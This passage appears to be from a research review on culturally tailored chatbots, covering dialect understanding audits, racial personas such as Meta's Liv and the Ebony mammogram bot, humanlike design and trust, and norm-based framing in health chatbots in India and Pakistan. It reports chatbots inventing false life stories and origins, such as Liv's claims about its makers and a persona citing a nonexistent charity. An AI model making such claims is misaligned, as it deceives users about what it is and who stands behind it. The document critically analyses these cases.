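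The tasks also differed. Alex gave children an example of how to reason, and they had to produce something similar. Hearing the example in the dialect they knew best might have made that easier. Basoah's participants only had to accept or reject half a sentence, which required no learning. The studies also measured different outcomes, since a child can learn from a classmate without trusting everything the classmate says.

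The agents also differed in continuity. Alex was a companion who played and worked with a child, and had gestures and things to say as well as a dialect. Basoah's agents were coloured labels that produced ten fragments each. Alex was also supposed to be another child, and children expect their friends to talk like them, while adults may not expect that of a search tool.

Cassell's team has suggested that the gain may occur because familiar speech takes less effort to process or because it creates rapport. To find out which, the team planned to vary Alex's apparent ethnicity and dialect independently, with children from different backgrounds. If ease of processing is the reason, Alex's appearance should make little difference to a child who speaks African American English. If rapport is the reason, an Alex who looks like the child might help even when speaking standard English.

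Finkelstein also describes a six-week comparison, under way in 2015, between an Alex who spoke only standard English and one who switched dialects according to the situation. Justine Cassell reports that children switch too, using more African American English in play than when practising a formal presentation, whether their partner was a child or a virtual peer. Agents that always use dialect, as Basoah's did, therefore poorly imitate people who choose when to use it. Cassell had already concluded in *Social Practice* (2009) that identity in virtual agents was more complicated than earlier designers assumed.

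Some evidence from adults is also favourable. In a German experiment that Finkelstein summarises, adults liked a virtual agent more when it spoke a non-standard dialect, and they shifted their own speech towards the agent's. However, liking an agent is not the same as trusting it, and German regional dialects don't carry the history of racism that African American English does in the United States.

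That history affects whether a system like Alex could reach a classroom. The teachers Finkelstein's team interviewed were very uncomfortable with using such a system, regardless of what children might learn from it. The Hechinger Report, an education news site, found that many educators, both Black and white, oppose any use of Black English in teaching. In response, Finkelstein planned a semester of work with about ten teachers, who would design classroom activities around Alex and revise them together.

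### Understanding a dialect without speaking it

How well a chatbot understands a dialect is a separate question from how it should talk. A chatbot could understand African American English perfectly but always answer in standard English, or it could greet users with "A'ight" and then misread their questions. Basoah's experiment didn't test understanding because participants never wrote to the agents.

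In *Alex*, Finkelstein, Ogan and colleagues (2011) demonstrated a version of the virtual classmate that combined the two abilities, classifying the child's dialect so that it could adjust to it. But a chatbot can recognise which dialect someone speaks and still fail to understand what they said.

Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025), in *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, set out a way to test understanding. A quality-of-service harm occurs when a system works less well for some people than for others. Their audit has five steps:

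1. Choose a chatbot.
2. Collect questions that its users would realistically ask.
3. Rewrite the questions in different dialects without changing their meaning.
4. Put every version to the chatbot.
5. Compare the quality of the answers.

The auditor needs no access to the model's inner workings, so an outside researcher or even an ordinary user can do it.

It is difficult to rewrite a text in another dialect without changing anything else. Harvey and colleagues criticise a set of paired tweets from earlier research, in which paid workers translated African American English into standard English. The workers often removed swear words and made the tweets more formal. If a model responded worse to the originals, the reason might be the swearing rather than the dialect. Basoah's translations have a similar problem, since they may have changed politeness along with dialect.

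Harvey and colleagues instead used Multi-VALUE, a program that applies grammatical rules documented by linguists. They took 30 example questions that Amazon had published for Rufus, its shopping chatbot, and produced versions in standard English and five other dialects. They also made less formal versions, without capitals or punctuation and then with typos, for a total of 720 prompts.

Rufus gave significantly more incorrect answers to prompts in African American, Indian and Singaporean English than to those in standard English. It also expressed uncertainty more often when prompted in Indian or Singaporean English. Typos worsened its responses, particularly in the minority dialects.

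Much of the trouble came from leaving out the word "is", as speakers of African American and Singaporean English can do. "Is this jacket machine washable?" then becomes "This jacket machine washable?" Rufus answered such product questions incorrectly 6% of the time when they included the verb (6 of 108 prompts). Without it, the error rate was 69% (25 of 36), because Rufus searched for other products instead of answering. Listing other jackets in fluent African American English would still leave the shopper's question unanswered.

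The 144 prompts in that comparison appear to be variations on only six questions, so the exact percentages could change with a different set. The dialect versions were generated by a program, Multi-VALUE, which left many of the Chicano English prompts unchanged and altered some of the Appalachian ones so heavily that the researchers had to discard them. Harvey and colleagues acknowledge that their results are evidence of bias against certain kinds of text, and that real speakers may write to a chatbot differently. The audit also describes Rufus soon after its launch in 2024. Newer models may well perform better, which anyone can check by repeating the test.

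Besides misunderstanding people who write in a minority dialect, a chatbot can talk down to them, even when its facts are right. Harvey and colleagues cite an experiment in which native speakers of various English dialects judged replies from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. The speakers found more stereotyping and condescension in the replies to prompts in minority dialects.

### Why understanding is the stronger demand

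A chatbot can answer your question without speaking your dialect, but if it doesn't understand your dialect, you have to rephrase the question in standard English or go without an answer. The same distinction applies to Spanish, which can be a style or a means of access. Misunderstandings can have serious consequences outside shopping, too. Harvey and colleagues describe a Louisiana Supreme Court opinion that treated a suspect's request for a "lawyer, dawg" as an ambiguous reference to a "lawyer dog".

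Some people want a chatbot to use their slang and others find it insulting, so any default will annoy somebody. Presumably, though, they all want the chatbot to understand them. It can do that without guessing their identity, because it only has to work out what the sentence means. A model that can interpret a sentence with a missing "is" will also help anyone who types in a hurry.

Some users want a chatbot that speaks their dialect, and the average result is a poor reason to deny them the option. About 120 of the 399 speakers of African American English preferred the agent that used their dialect, and one of them said it was the first time they had seen an AI do so. Basoah and colleagues also worry that if every chatbot uses standard English, people will go on treating it as the only proper way to talk.

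Letting people choose how much dialect they hear would avoid much of the conflict. Finkelstein describes Trinbago Adventures, an educational game that gives Caribbean students this choice. A chatbot for adults could offer a similar setting, with standard English as the default.

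## Chatbots given a racial identity or made to seem human

Some designers give a chatbot a race, a family and a past, which goes further than hinting at an identity through a group's slang. This life story may not change the chatbot's advice, though its references to traditions and history can make it look like deep tailoring. The story is also untrue, and people disagree about how much that matters.

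### Liv

Meta launched 28 AI characters on Facebook and Instagram that users could follow and message, including an alien, a detective and a grandfather (Meta, 2023). Another was Liv, whose profile read "Proud Black queer momma of 2 & truth-teller". Morrow (2025) reports in *Meta scrambles to delete its own AI accounts after backlash intensifies* that Meta labelled the profile "AI managed by Meta" and put a small watermark on its photos, including those of Liv's "children" at the beach.

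Many of the characters attracted few users. Interest revived in late December 2024, after a Meta vice president told the Financial Times that the company expected AI characters to exist on its platforms much as people's accounts do. The columnist Karen Attiah then questioned Liv and reproduced the conversation in *I talked to Meta's Black AI character. Here's what she told me* (The Washington Post, 2025).

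Liv opened by asking Attiah to "spill the tea". It said it had a Black father with family in Georgia and a white mother of Irish and Polish descent. When Attiah asked how it celebrated its African American heritage, Liv mentioned soul food for Juneteenth and Kwanzaa and added that "my mom's fried chicken and collard greens are famous". Liv had just described its mother as white. A white woman could be known for her collard greens, but the model more likely generated the line to fit the words "African American", without accounting for the family it had invented.

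Attiah called this "digital blackface", a term for the use of Black speech, images and stereotypes by people who aren't Black. In NPR's *Why critics say Meta's chatbot is 'digital blackface'* (2025), she compared the bot's answers about heritage to a Hallmark card. She also objected to Meta's stated purpose for the characters, which was to make its apps more "entertaining and engaging". She worried that people struggling with their own identity might become attached to such a bot.

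Liv also described its background differently to different users. It told one white journalist that it had grown up in an Italian American home, and other users that it was Ethiopian and Italian. When Attiah asked about this, Liv replied that its makers had given it tools for guessing users' backgrounds from how they wrote. It also claimed that its team of 12 included no Black people. Several news reports repeated this claim, but Attiah warned readers not to take Liv's statements as fact.

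Her warning was sensible, because what a chatbot writes about its own origins may be made up, just like its childhood. Another character, Grandpa Brian, wrote to Morrow that it was a retired African American businessman from Harlem and that its life story came from interviews by a charity. That charity doesn't exist. Liv's changing ancestry would be tailoring only if Meta built Liv to match its race to the user's. The model may instead have made up a new family whenever somebody asked.

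Meta removed Liv and the other 27 characters on 3 January 2025, while Attiah was still chatting. *Meta deletes 2023 AI-generated profiles after uproar* (2025) reports that a spokeswoman told Axios the company was deleting the accounts to fix a bug that stopped people from blocking them. She told CNN that the accounts had been part of "an early experiment". Neither statement addressed the objections about race, and Meta did not respond to NPR.

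The affair shows how badly a racial persona can go wrong, but a handful of conversations, mostly with people who had come to test the bot, can't establish how common the reaction was.

### How cultural markers flatten a group

The trouble with Liv comes from combining all the most likely details in one character. Each detail is plausible by itself, since many African American families celebrate Juneteenth and many cook collard greens.

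If 60% of a group's members celebrate a certain holiday, an accurate novelist who invented ten members would give the holiday to about six of them. A language model that produces a typical member each time may give it to all ten. If the model does the same with a dish, a style of music and a hero, the ten characters become nearly identical. Yet if each of these four details is true of 60% of members and the details are unrelated, only about 13% of real members have all four (0.6⁴ ≈ 0.13).

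The details chosen also tend to be the ones that set the group apart. Kimchi is included because it marks a character as Korean, while a long commute or a dislike of spreadsheets is left out because it doesn't. The resulting character consists entirely of differences from the majority. Claire, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Stereotypically Yours*, cite an earlier audit in which AI-written Asian personas relied on markers such as "immigrant" and "kimchi". They note that even flattering traits, such as resilience, can reduce people in this way.

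### An audit of race-coded personas

Claire and colleagues tested whether race changes a persona when the prompt mentions no food, holidays or traits. They told three small language models to answer as people with 300 different combinations of race, gender, age and income. The models completed two questionnaires, originally written for people, three times for each persona.

The aggression questionnaire has 29 statements, such as "If somebody hits me, I hit back", and scores run from 29 to 145. The submissiveness questionnaire has 16, such as "I avoid direct eye contact", and scores run from 16 to 80. The table shows how much each male persona's scores differed from those of a White man of the same age and income. Figures in brackets are not statistically significant.

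| Persona | Aggression: GPT-5-nano | Aggression: Ministral-14B | Aggression: Qwen 3.5-9B | Submissiveness: GPT-5-nano | Submissiveness: Ministral-14B | Submissiveness: Qwen 3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | −10.3 | +9.2 | (+1.5) | +5.9 | +11.8 | +5.0 |
| Black | (+1.1) | +21.3 | +7.7 | (−0.8) | +3.4 | (−0.2) |
| Hispanic | (−0.2) | +24.6 | +9.5 | (+0.8) | +7.9 | +3.5 |
| Indigenous | (+3.0) | +32.5 | +10.3 | (+0.2) | +7.2 | +3.3 |

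The largest gap, 32.5 points, came from a single word in the prompt and is more than one point per statement on a five-point scale. The only stereotype all three models shared was the submissive Asian man. For aggression, the direction of the difference varied by model, so someone who asked two apps for the same Asian companion could get quite different characters.

Ministral rated all four minority personas as both more aggressive and more submissive than the White one, even though the two traits are nearly opposites. Claire and colleagues found the same combination for low-income personas in every model, and suggest that the models are attributing low social status in general. This might also explain Ministral's ratings of the minority personas.

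Much of Ministral's gap also came from its unusually mild White personas. Averaged over gender, age and income, they scored 76 on aggression, compared with 97 and 94 in the other two models. Indigenous personas scored between 103 and 108 in all three models.

A persona's questionnaire answers may not match its behavior in conversation. One that calls itself submissive might still argue with its user. Claire and colleagues didn't compare the scores with those of real people, so the audit measures how the personas differ but not which portrayal is accurate. Larger models may also behave differently. GPT-5-nano's near-zero racial gaps for three of the four groups suggest that developers can reduce at least some of these stereotypes, although its low-income personas still scored 13 points higher on aggression than middle-income ones.

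### What companion users wanted

Claire and colleagues then interviewed 12 Americans who used chatbots as companions. Each participant created a companion by choosing its race and gender, then talked to two versions of it without knowing which was which. The researchers instructed one version to play the chosen race and bring it up naturally, and the other to treat itself as having no race and never claim one, even if the user asked.

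The first version produced lines such as "Growing up as an Asian woman, I've learned to balance gratitude with boundaries." One participant called the references to race "forced", and another found them disorienting. Only one person preferred it, and the vast majority preferred the version with no race.

They still did not want a generic companion. The participant who found the racial references forced also complained that the other version was "not trying to be culturally aligned at all" and wanted something subtler. Another expected little difference in general, except perhaps "some certain sports or some certain foods". One participant who had made a Black companion was frustrated that it seemed too meek, because he thought Black people "always want to defend themselves". Another also expected Black men to be tough, but was pleased that her companion wasn't.

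Some participants even thought the version with no race played their chosen race better. The page still displayed their choice beside the conversation, so they probably read ordinary answers as an Asian or Black person's answers. A companion may therefore need fewer racial markers than designers think, because the user fills in the rest, though possibly with stereotypes.

Twelve interviews can't establish how common any of these views are. Race hardly came up in pilots where people played out ordinary scenes, such as meeting at a party. To make it more relevant, the researchers gave participants opening questions that would be unusual between new acquaintances, such as whether the companion would use violence to protect its rights. Most participants had never given a companion a race before.

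### Ebony, the breast cancer chatbot

In *A randomized factorial experiment to optimize the design*, Langevin, Kalidindi and colleagues (2026) tested a chatbot persona with a medical purpose, whereas Liv's was meant to entertain. They worked with Cierra Sisters, a support organisation for Black women with breast cancer, to design a chatbot that encourages Black women to book a mammogram. Black women in the United States are more likely than White women to be diagnosed late with breast cancer and to die of it.

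The chatbot was presented as a Black woman called Ebony. The organisation's founder chose her picture, and a member of an earlier focus group suggested the name. Ebony was a primary care doctor in some versions and a breast cancer survivor in others. She spoke either directly ("you", "now") or politely ("we", "would you like to…?"). A control version gave the same facts about breast cancer in Black women, but had no name, picture or first-person language.

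In late 2022, 494 Black women aged 40 to 74 each watched an animation of one version of the chatbot. They then rated how much they trusted it and how likely they would be to use it to book a mammogram.

| Version | Trust (1 to 5) | Intention to use (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| No persona | 3.54 | 3.50 |
| Doctor, direct | 3.68 | 3.60 |
| Doctor, polite | 3.73 | 3.84 |
| Survivor, direct | 3.68 | 3.36 |
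| Survivor, polite | 3.68 | 3.58 |

Langevin and colleagues conclude that a polite doctor may increase trust and intention to use. The polite doctor scored higher than the control on both (p = .04 for each), but the overall tests for any difference among the five versions were not significant for trust (p = .29) or intention (p = .07). The results clearly supported only one of the team's six hypotheses, that the doctor would raise trust, and one such result among six tests could be due to chance.

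The contrast between the polite and direct versions is also doubtful, because participants rated them about equally polite and about equally direct.

Even a clear advantage for Ebony would be hard to attribute to her race. No group saw a White doctor or a doctor with no stated race, so any benefit could come from having a character at all. The control was also colder than it needed to be. One woman who saw it said it could at least have started with "Hi" or "Hello".

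The written comments are more informative than the averages. One participant wrote, "Finally someone with melanin features," and a woman in the control group suggested adding an African American avatar. Others disliked the hooped earrings or the name. "Why Dr. Ebony? Very stereotypical," one wrote, and another thought "Dr. Melissa" or "Dr. Joan" would have worked just as well. Eleven women in the doctor groups and five in the survivor groups objected to the name, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only about 4% of those who commented on Ebony complained about her name. Still, Black women had made these choices for the project, so involving the community doesn't guarantee that its members will agree.

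The survivor's story bothered people for a different reason. "I do not like that the chatbot says having a mammogram saved her life," one woman wrote. "She is just a chatbot." Another said the claim made it feel "a little untrustworthy".

### Does seeming human lead to trust?

Designers who give a chatbot a name and a personality often expect these human cues to raise trust, as Nass's theory suggests. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) tested this expectation in two experiments with 3,500 people in ten countries.

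In the first study, 1,100 people chatted with GPT-4o for about four minutes about everyday topics such as food. The researchers didn't vary the chatbot. Everyone knew it was software, yet 68% rated it as somewhat or completely humanlike. When participants explained their impressions in their own words, they mostly mentioned how the conversation flowed (32%), whether the chatbot understood their point of view (24%) and how fast it replied (23%), and hardly anyone mentioned consciousness or a soul.

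The second experiment covered six of the countries, with 400 people in each, and varied two sets of cues independently:

- **Design.** The more human version had a local first name such as Alex, a human emoji, informal language, and replies that varied in length and speed. The other had a robot emoji and a steady, neutral delivery.
- **Sociability.** The more human version was warm, asked friendly follow-up questions and adapted to the user's style. The other kept to facts and the task.

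Together, the two sets raised ratings of how human the chatbot seemed by 0.39 points on a five-point scale. Each set alone raised them by about 0.2.

The researchers measured trust by how many points participants risked in a game with the chatbot. Each participant received 100 points, which they could exchange for a cash bonus, and decided how many to send to the chatbot. The researchers tripled the points sent, and the chatbot decided how many to return. For example, a participant who sends 40 points keeps 60, and the chatbot receives 120. If the chatbot returns half, the participant ends up with 120 points, and if it returns nothing, the participant ends up with 60.

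People sent almost exactly the same amount to the most and least human versions of the chatbot (d = 0.002, p = .97). The experiment had about 600 people per version, and further tests ruled out any difference larger than d = 0.20. Self-reported trust didn't rise significantly either, but engagement increased, with people sending more messages to the most human version (d = 0.25). A company that judged success by message counts would therefore see an improvement even though trust hadn't measurably changed.

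Schimmelpfennig and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. The human cues didn't change people's views of the chatbot's competence or intelligence, and people may need to think it is competent before they trust it.

The researchers told participants that the chatbot wanted to maximise its own points in the game, which is a good reason not to trust it, however friendly it seems. Handing over points after a chat about cooking is also very different from following medical advice. The experiment tested whether people trust a chatbot more when it seems more human, not whether they trust it more when it seems to share their background, since a local first name is only a weak sign of group membership.

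The results also varied by country, but these comparisons are exploratory. The most human version seemed significantly more human in Brazil, Germany and the United States, but not in Egypt, India or Japan. In Brazil, human cues were associated with more engagement and more self-reported trust. In Japan, people who used the version with human design but little warmth reported less trust and less desire to use it again.

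With only about 100 people per version in each country, the experiment could reliably detect only fairly large effects (d = 0.40). The researchers also estimated three effects on six outcomes in six countries, for a total of 108 estimates, and about five of those would come out significant by chance alone. The pattern is worth testing in a larger study in Brazil and Japan, but it is too weak a basis for giving Brazilian users a friendly chatbot and Japanese users a robotic one.

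### The honesty objection

A chatbot that introduces itself as a Black mother or a fellow Muslim implies a membership it can't have, because it has no ancestors, faith or upbringing. This is most objectionable when the claim gives the user a reason to believe something. For example, a survivor's statement that a mammogram saved her life is evidence for having one only if it's true. Shared membership can also suggest a shared stake, so a chatbot called Luis that recommends a shelter may seem like a neighbour who might have to sleep there too.

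By this standard, "Dr. Ebony" is at least as misleading as Ebony the survivor, because it implies a medical qualification. Participants complained more about the survivor, perhaps because a chatbot can give the advice a doctor would but can't have had cancer. A first name alone implies much less, although a designer who picks it for its ethnicity presumably hopes users will infer that the chatbot has that ethnicity.

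People usually defend a chatbot's invented life story by saying that users know they are talking to software, so the story is fiction, as in a novel, and not a lie. This is a fair defence of many companion apps, where users choose the fiction by designing their own companion. It is weaker for Liv, whose story came from Meta's product, or for a health service that contacts patients who never asked for a character.

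Even when people know that a chatbot is software, they may object to the identity or life story it has been given, or treat it as a source on a real group. Meta had labelled Liv as AI, and its critics knew this. They objected to a company's use of a Black identity, which the label didn't change. The women who objected to Ebony's cancer story did so because they knew she was a chatbot. Some of the companion users whom Claire and colleagues interviewed knew that the companion was artificial but still hoped to learn from it how people of another race see things. Claire and colleagues recommend that apps mark such characters' life stories as fictional and explain that a character doesn't represent a community.

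None of these experiments can show how disclosure affects trust, because none compared people who were told the chatbot was a machine with people who weren't. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues told everyone that the chatbot was a language model, so their null result may depend on disclosure. Users who mistook the chatbot for a person might have sent it more points.

A direct test could have every participant use the same chatbot, Ebony, and vary only the label beneath her picture. One group would see only "automated assistant", and another would also read that Ebony is a fictional character whom Black breast cancer survivors helped to write. If the second group trusted Ebony less, the persona had been gaining trust from a false impression that the usual label doesn't correct.

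### Deep tailoring without a claimed identity

A chatbot can use deep tailoring without an invented life story. In the invented answer about diabetes and Ramadan, the chatbot explains the exemption from fasting without claiming to be Muslim. A county's chatbot can plan an evacuation around grandparents without pretending to have grandparents itself. In Yin's exercise experiment, Catalina could have suggested a walk with relatives without telling the story about visiting her mother.

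Some of Langevin's participants wanted deeper content of this kind. When the chatbot told them that Black women die of breast cancer at higher rates, they wanted it to explain why. One hated seeing the statistic without its environmental, economic and systemic causes, because readers might assume "some flaw in being a Black woman". A chatbot with no name could explain those causes as well as Ebony could.

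The control version gives a rough idea of what a designer might lose by leaving out the persona. Its trust score was 0.17 points below the average for the two doctors, with a 95% interval from 0.01 to 0.33. Part of that gap may come from its cold tone, which a greeting could fix. However, nobody has compared deep content with a persona to the same content without one, so the actual loss is unknown.

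Some users value seeing someone like themselves, and a service can offer that honestly. One woman suggested that a real survivor introduce the chatbot by saying that she had had breast cancer and was using a chatbot to explain her advice. With the survivor's permission, the service could show her photograph and quote her account. It could also name the local organisation that helped write the messages. Users would then have a real person or group to judge and complain to.

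### Treating everyone alike, or adapting to each group

Designers of a chatbot with no claimed identity still have to decide whether it should answer different people differently. Claire and colleagues draw on work by Lucy and colleagues that describes two views of fair behaviour: invariance, in which a system should behave identically towards all social groups, and adaptation, in which it should vary its behaviour to suit them.

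An invariant chatbot ignores race, so it can't act on racial guesses, such as offering someone fried chicken. But Claire and colleagues argue that the behaviour it repeats for everyone will usually be the majority's, starting with standard English, and they describe the result as a kind of erasure. Adaptation avoids this by recognising that groups differ, but somebody has to decide what each group is like, and the audit shows how crudely a language model may do that.

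The two views conflict less when the chatbot has some information about the individual. For example, it could ask everyone with diabetes whether they plan to fast, and change the meal plan for those who do. It would then apply the same rule to everyone and still give advice that fits the person. One of the companion users similarly suggested that a chatbot should ask people about their preferences and principles before adapting to them.

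The conflict is sharper when the chatbot has only a group label for the user, as the hurricane chatbot did. The label is still sometimes relevant. A Black woman who asks about mammograms may want to know that Black women tend to receive later diagnoses, which an answer written for the average woman would leave out. But one participant thought that Ebony came on "a bit strong with the 'black women/white women' thing". A chatbot could give everyone the general advice first and then offer figures for particular groups, so that users can choose whether to see them.

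## Health chatbots in India and Pakistan that work with social and religious norms

India has nearly a million community health workers known as ASHAs (Accredited Social Health Activists), women who advise local families on pregnancy, birth and vaccination. When unsure, many ask another ASHA before they ask a supervisor. In *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots*, Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain (2025) tested whether a chatbot's advice is more persuasive when it appeals to this reliance on peers or to the health department's authority.

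They showed 61 ASHAs in rural Rajasthan screenshots of four WhatsApp chatbots that gave the same health advice in different framings. These are shortened versions of the answers about when to give BCG, the tuberculosis vaccine:

| Framing | Answer |
|---|---|
| Neutral | Give it at birth or, if the baby missed it, within the first year. |
| What others do | 84% of ASHAs in your block give it at birth. If the baby missed it, give it within the first year. |
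| A peer's story | Radhika, an ASHA in your area, said to give it at birth, or within the first year if the baby missed it. |
| Authority | Health Department guidelines say you must give it at birth or, if the baby missed it, as soon as possible within the first year. |

Each worker compared the chatbots in two pairs and chose the one she preferred from each. She then read four other exchanges and said whether she would follow the advice. About half of the answers were wrong. Two of the questions were routine, and two involved a conflict between official protocol and local circumstances, such as a family resisting a hospital birth.

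### What the workers preferred and what they followed

The last two columns combine the routine and difficult questions, using counts worked out from the published percentages.

| Framing | Times preferred (of 61) | Would follow right advice | Would follow wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A peer's story | 53 | 24 of 28 (86%) | 34 of 36 (94%) |
| What others do | 36 | 23 of 29 (79%) | 20 of 29 (69%) |
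| Neutral | 22 | 21 of 25 (84%) | 18 of 33 (55%) |
| Authority | 11 | 35 of 39 (90%) | 2 of 25 (8%) |

The framing had little effect on how often workers accepted right advice but a very large effect on how often they accepted wrong advice. The more popular each of the four chatbots was, the more often workers accepted its wrong advice. Choosing a chatbot only by workers' preference would therefore have meant choosing the one whose mistakes they were least likely to catch.

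The gap between the peer's story and the official voice is far too large to be due to chance, even with so few answers. Wadhwa and colleagues also conclude that the framing mattered more when the questions were difficult, but the evidence for that is much weaker. Participants accepted the peer's wrong advice 18 out of 20 times on routine questions and 16 out of 16 times on difficult ones, a difference of only two answers.

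### Why a peer's story was so persuasive

The researchers attribute the result to "situated trust". An ASHA usually has good reason to listen to a colleague, who knows which referrals will go through and which compromises a family will accept, and who has to live with the consequences of bad advice. A chatbot that quotes Radhika prompts the same trust, even though nobody is accountable for the story.

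One worker read that a child who misses the measles-rubella vaccine at nine months should not get it later. She had never heard this, but the chatbot added that another ASHA from her health centre had given the same advice, so she assumed it was a new rule that her training hadn't covered.

The official voice had the opposite effect. One worker said she already knew the right answer, but when the wrong one came in that style, "I slowed down and compared." Others disliked the style for much the same reason. "It felt like it was checking me instead of helping me," one said. Another recalled a supervisor who scolded her in front of 15 colleagues for entering 1,000 vaccine vials instead of 100, after which she stopped asking about her mistakes. Workers had to read the official chatbot's answers in the study, but in the field they could avoid it, and its style would then do nothing to make them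 more careful.

Wadhwa and colleagues therefore suggest that a chatbot should change its voice to suit the situation. It could tell peer stories while a worker is exploring a subject, and cite the guideline when she asks about a dose or a referral. It could also combine the two by saying that Radhika kept counselling a hesitant family and that the guidelines recommend the same. No trial has tested either idea yet, and a combined message might make a wrong answer more convincing.

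### How close the study comes to isolating a deep cue

This is one of the better attempts to test a deep cue by itself. The study changed the social reason for following the advice while keeping the language, platform and recommendation the same. Using screenshots also avoided the variation that a live language model would have added. ASHAs turn to their peers first, so the peer's story draws on a norm that affects their behaviour, which is what Resnicow meant by deep structure. As with the family arguments in Murali's exercise study, though, the cultural tailoring adds a new reason to follow the advice but leaves most of the advice unchanged.

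The chatbot's name, picture and tone also changed with the framing. The official chatbot displayed the department's emblem, and the peer chatbot showed an ASHA holding a card. No group saw a surface-only version, such as the neutral answer with an ASHA's picture and a friendly tone, so these surface features, rather than the story about Radhika, may have led workers to accept the chatbot's mistakes so readily.

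The framings also turned the same advice into different factual claims. According to the wrong official answer on hospital births, ASHAs should not insist under department guidelines when a family refuses, which an ASHA who has studied those guidelines can recognise as false. According to the wrong peer answer, an ASHA at the local health centre had stopped counselling such a family, which could easily be true. The official framing may therefore have protected workers partly because they could check its claims.

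An official emblem might make a pregnant woman who has never seen the guidelines more likely to accept a chatbot's mistake. The study did not include patients, and the ASHAs who took part had an average of 15 years' experience to check the answers against, which she would not have.

The workers also only said what they would do, and nobody acted on the advice. As in the hurricane and exercise experiments, nobody outside the group saw the tailored versions, so the effect may not be specific to the workers' culture. Finally, the researchers took the types of norm from social psychology, and they acknowledge that caste or kinship may affect whose advice an ASHA listens to in ways these types miss.

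### A feminine verb in Roman Urdu

In Pakistan, a norm affected what one woman felt able to ask a chatbot. For *Designing Around Stigma*, Shahnawaz, Shafique and colleagues (2026) held workshops with 30 women at a college in Lahore and used what they learned to build a WhatsApp chatbot about menstrual health. It ran on GPT-4o and drew on answers that a gynaecologist had checked. Thirteen women aged 18 to 22 then exchanged 403 messages with it over two weeks. Ten wrote in Roman Urdu (Urdu in Latin letters) or a mixture of Urdu and English.

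The designers had not given the chatbot a gender, but its Urdu did. A surface feature then acquired its effect in several steps:

1. Urdu verbs can mark the speaker's gender. A woman says "karungi" for "I will do", and a man says "karunga".
2. GPT-4o referred to itself with the feminine form.
3. A user noticed the form and concluded that the chatbot was female.
4. Islamic norms in Pakistan expect women to limit unnecessary contact with unrelated men, and most women there prefer a female gynaecologist.
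5. The user therefore felt able to ask questions that she would have hesitated to ask a man.

The user said she had "a little issue" at first because she didn't know whether the chatbot was male or female. She "started questioning" once she had decided it was female.

The cue is a single vowel at the end of a verb, a very superficial form of tailoring. It mattered because of the norm in the fourth step, and someone who doesn't hold that norm would have little reason to care. The effect also depends on the language, and the three women who wrote only in English may never have seen a gendered verb.

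However, only this one woman clearly described the whole sequence. A second also thought of the computer behind the chatbot as having a gender. Others called it a machine, a robot or AI, and one reasoned that no human could type so fast. But the workshops suggest that the underlying worry is more common. When the researchers asked why women didn't put such questions to My AI, Snapchat's chatbot, one answered, "It is possible there is a male behind and not a female."

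Her answer is about the person behind the chatbot, whose gender a verb ending can't reveal. Another user told her interviewer that she would adjust her questions to the gender of whoever would read them. The research team in this study did read the messages, and all its members were women. But the chatbot would have used the same verb ending if men had been reading, and the woman who found it reassuring would have been misled.

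Other designers have chosen a female persona on purpose. *Kya family planning after marriage hoti hai?* (Deva, Ramani and colleagues, 2025) describes two such chatbots from India: SnehAI, based on a popular television character, and FeedPal, modelled on trusted maternal health workers. Shahnawaz and colleagues also recommend a "female" helper, but warn that it may encourage over-reliance or obscure that the chatbot is fallible and not human. They also recommend telling users who can see their messages, which is a better safeguard because feminine verb forms only seem to indicate who is reading.

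Researchers could fairly easily test this by giving women the same chatbot with feminine verbs, masculine verbs or wording that avoids both, and comparing which subjects the women raise.

### Checking the advice

The women in Lahore often checked the chatbot's answers against other sources, a practice the researchers call "layered trust". One accepted that painkillers are safe during a period, despite a common belief that they are harmful, but took a medicine she already knew. Another asked her sister before passing on a recommendation for ibuprofen to a friend in pain. Others checked Google, and one of them found that a single answer matched and decided the rest must be right.

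These checks are only as reliable as their source. A sister may know which painkiller the family tolerates, but relatives had also passed on some of the myths. Older relatives had told one workshop participant not to use pads because they might harm her married life, and one user valued the chatbot because it contradicted her family's beliefs. The researchers saw no harmful or clinically inaccurate answers during the two weeks, so the study can't show whether the women's checks would have caught one. The Indian study planted mistakes, which allowed it to find that a peer's endorsement could dispel a worker's doubts.

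### When the trust is deserved

Users have good reason to trust a chatbot that carries an authority's name if that authority stands behind the answers. Dennison, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Culturally Aligned AI Systems For Social Good in Non-Western Contexts*, studied eight systems already in use. In one, CataractBot, doctors reviewed every message before it went to an eye patient, and a badge marked the answers they had verified. PROMPTS, a text-message service that about 350,000 women use in Ghana, Kenya and Nigeria, carried the names of county governments, which had signed formal agreements. It sent medical questions to human experts and used a language model only for the others. Users might trust unchecked answers just as much if they appeared under a government emblem, but that trust would be much less deserved.

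A peer's story deserves trust if the peer exists and the question is one that peers can answer. A colleague may be the best person to ask about persuading a reluctant grandmother, but her experience can't establish the correct vaccination schedule. The researchers invented Radhika and told the workers so afterwards, but a service in regular use would need true stories from real peers.

Shared norms about gender can make a woman comfortable enough to ask a chatbot a question, which is valuable, but they are no evidence that the answer is correct.

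### The objection that tailoring entrenches norms

Members of a group often disagree about its norms. In Pakistan, activists campaign publicly against the taboos around menstruation, and some have faced harassment and threats. A private chatbot that seems female suits a woman who would rather not discuss her periods with men, but it may also reinforce the idea that nobody should discuss them openly.

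Shahnawaz and colleagues raise this objection themselves. They reply that designers can't quickly undo patriarchy and have no right to tell women to live differently to suit a product. Many women used the chatbot because it was private, and the researchers hope that such conversations will gradually weaken the taboo. Some of the conversations offer slight support for this. When one user objected that most people say pads cause infection, the chatbot explained that the risk comes from poor hygiene. Users also asked about pregnancy, fertility and urinary infections, which had not come up in the group workshops. But the researchers didn't measure whether users went on to speak more openly with other people, as their reply predicts.

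Discretion can also make advice less clear. In *Beyond the Rubric*, Dey, Manvi S and colleagues (2025) tested Myna Bolo, a reproductive health chatbot for women in an underserved community in Mumbai, on questions from HealthBench, OpenAI's set of medical test questions. For a woman whose period was two weeks late, Myna Bolo suggested a pregnancy test "if there's a chance". It received no credit because HealthBench's marking scheme required an explicit recommendation to test if she was sexually active. Dey and colleagues defend the vaguer wording because of Indian taboos on sex before marriage, and consider the two versions functionally equivalent. But a woman with little sex education may not know that the "chance" depends on whether she has had sex. The chatbot could explain in general terms how pregnancy happens, without asking or assuming anything about her.

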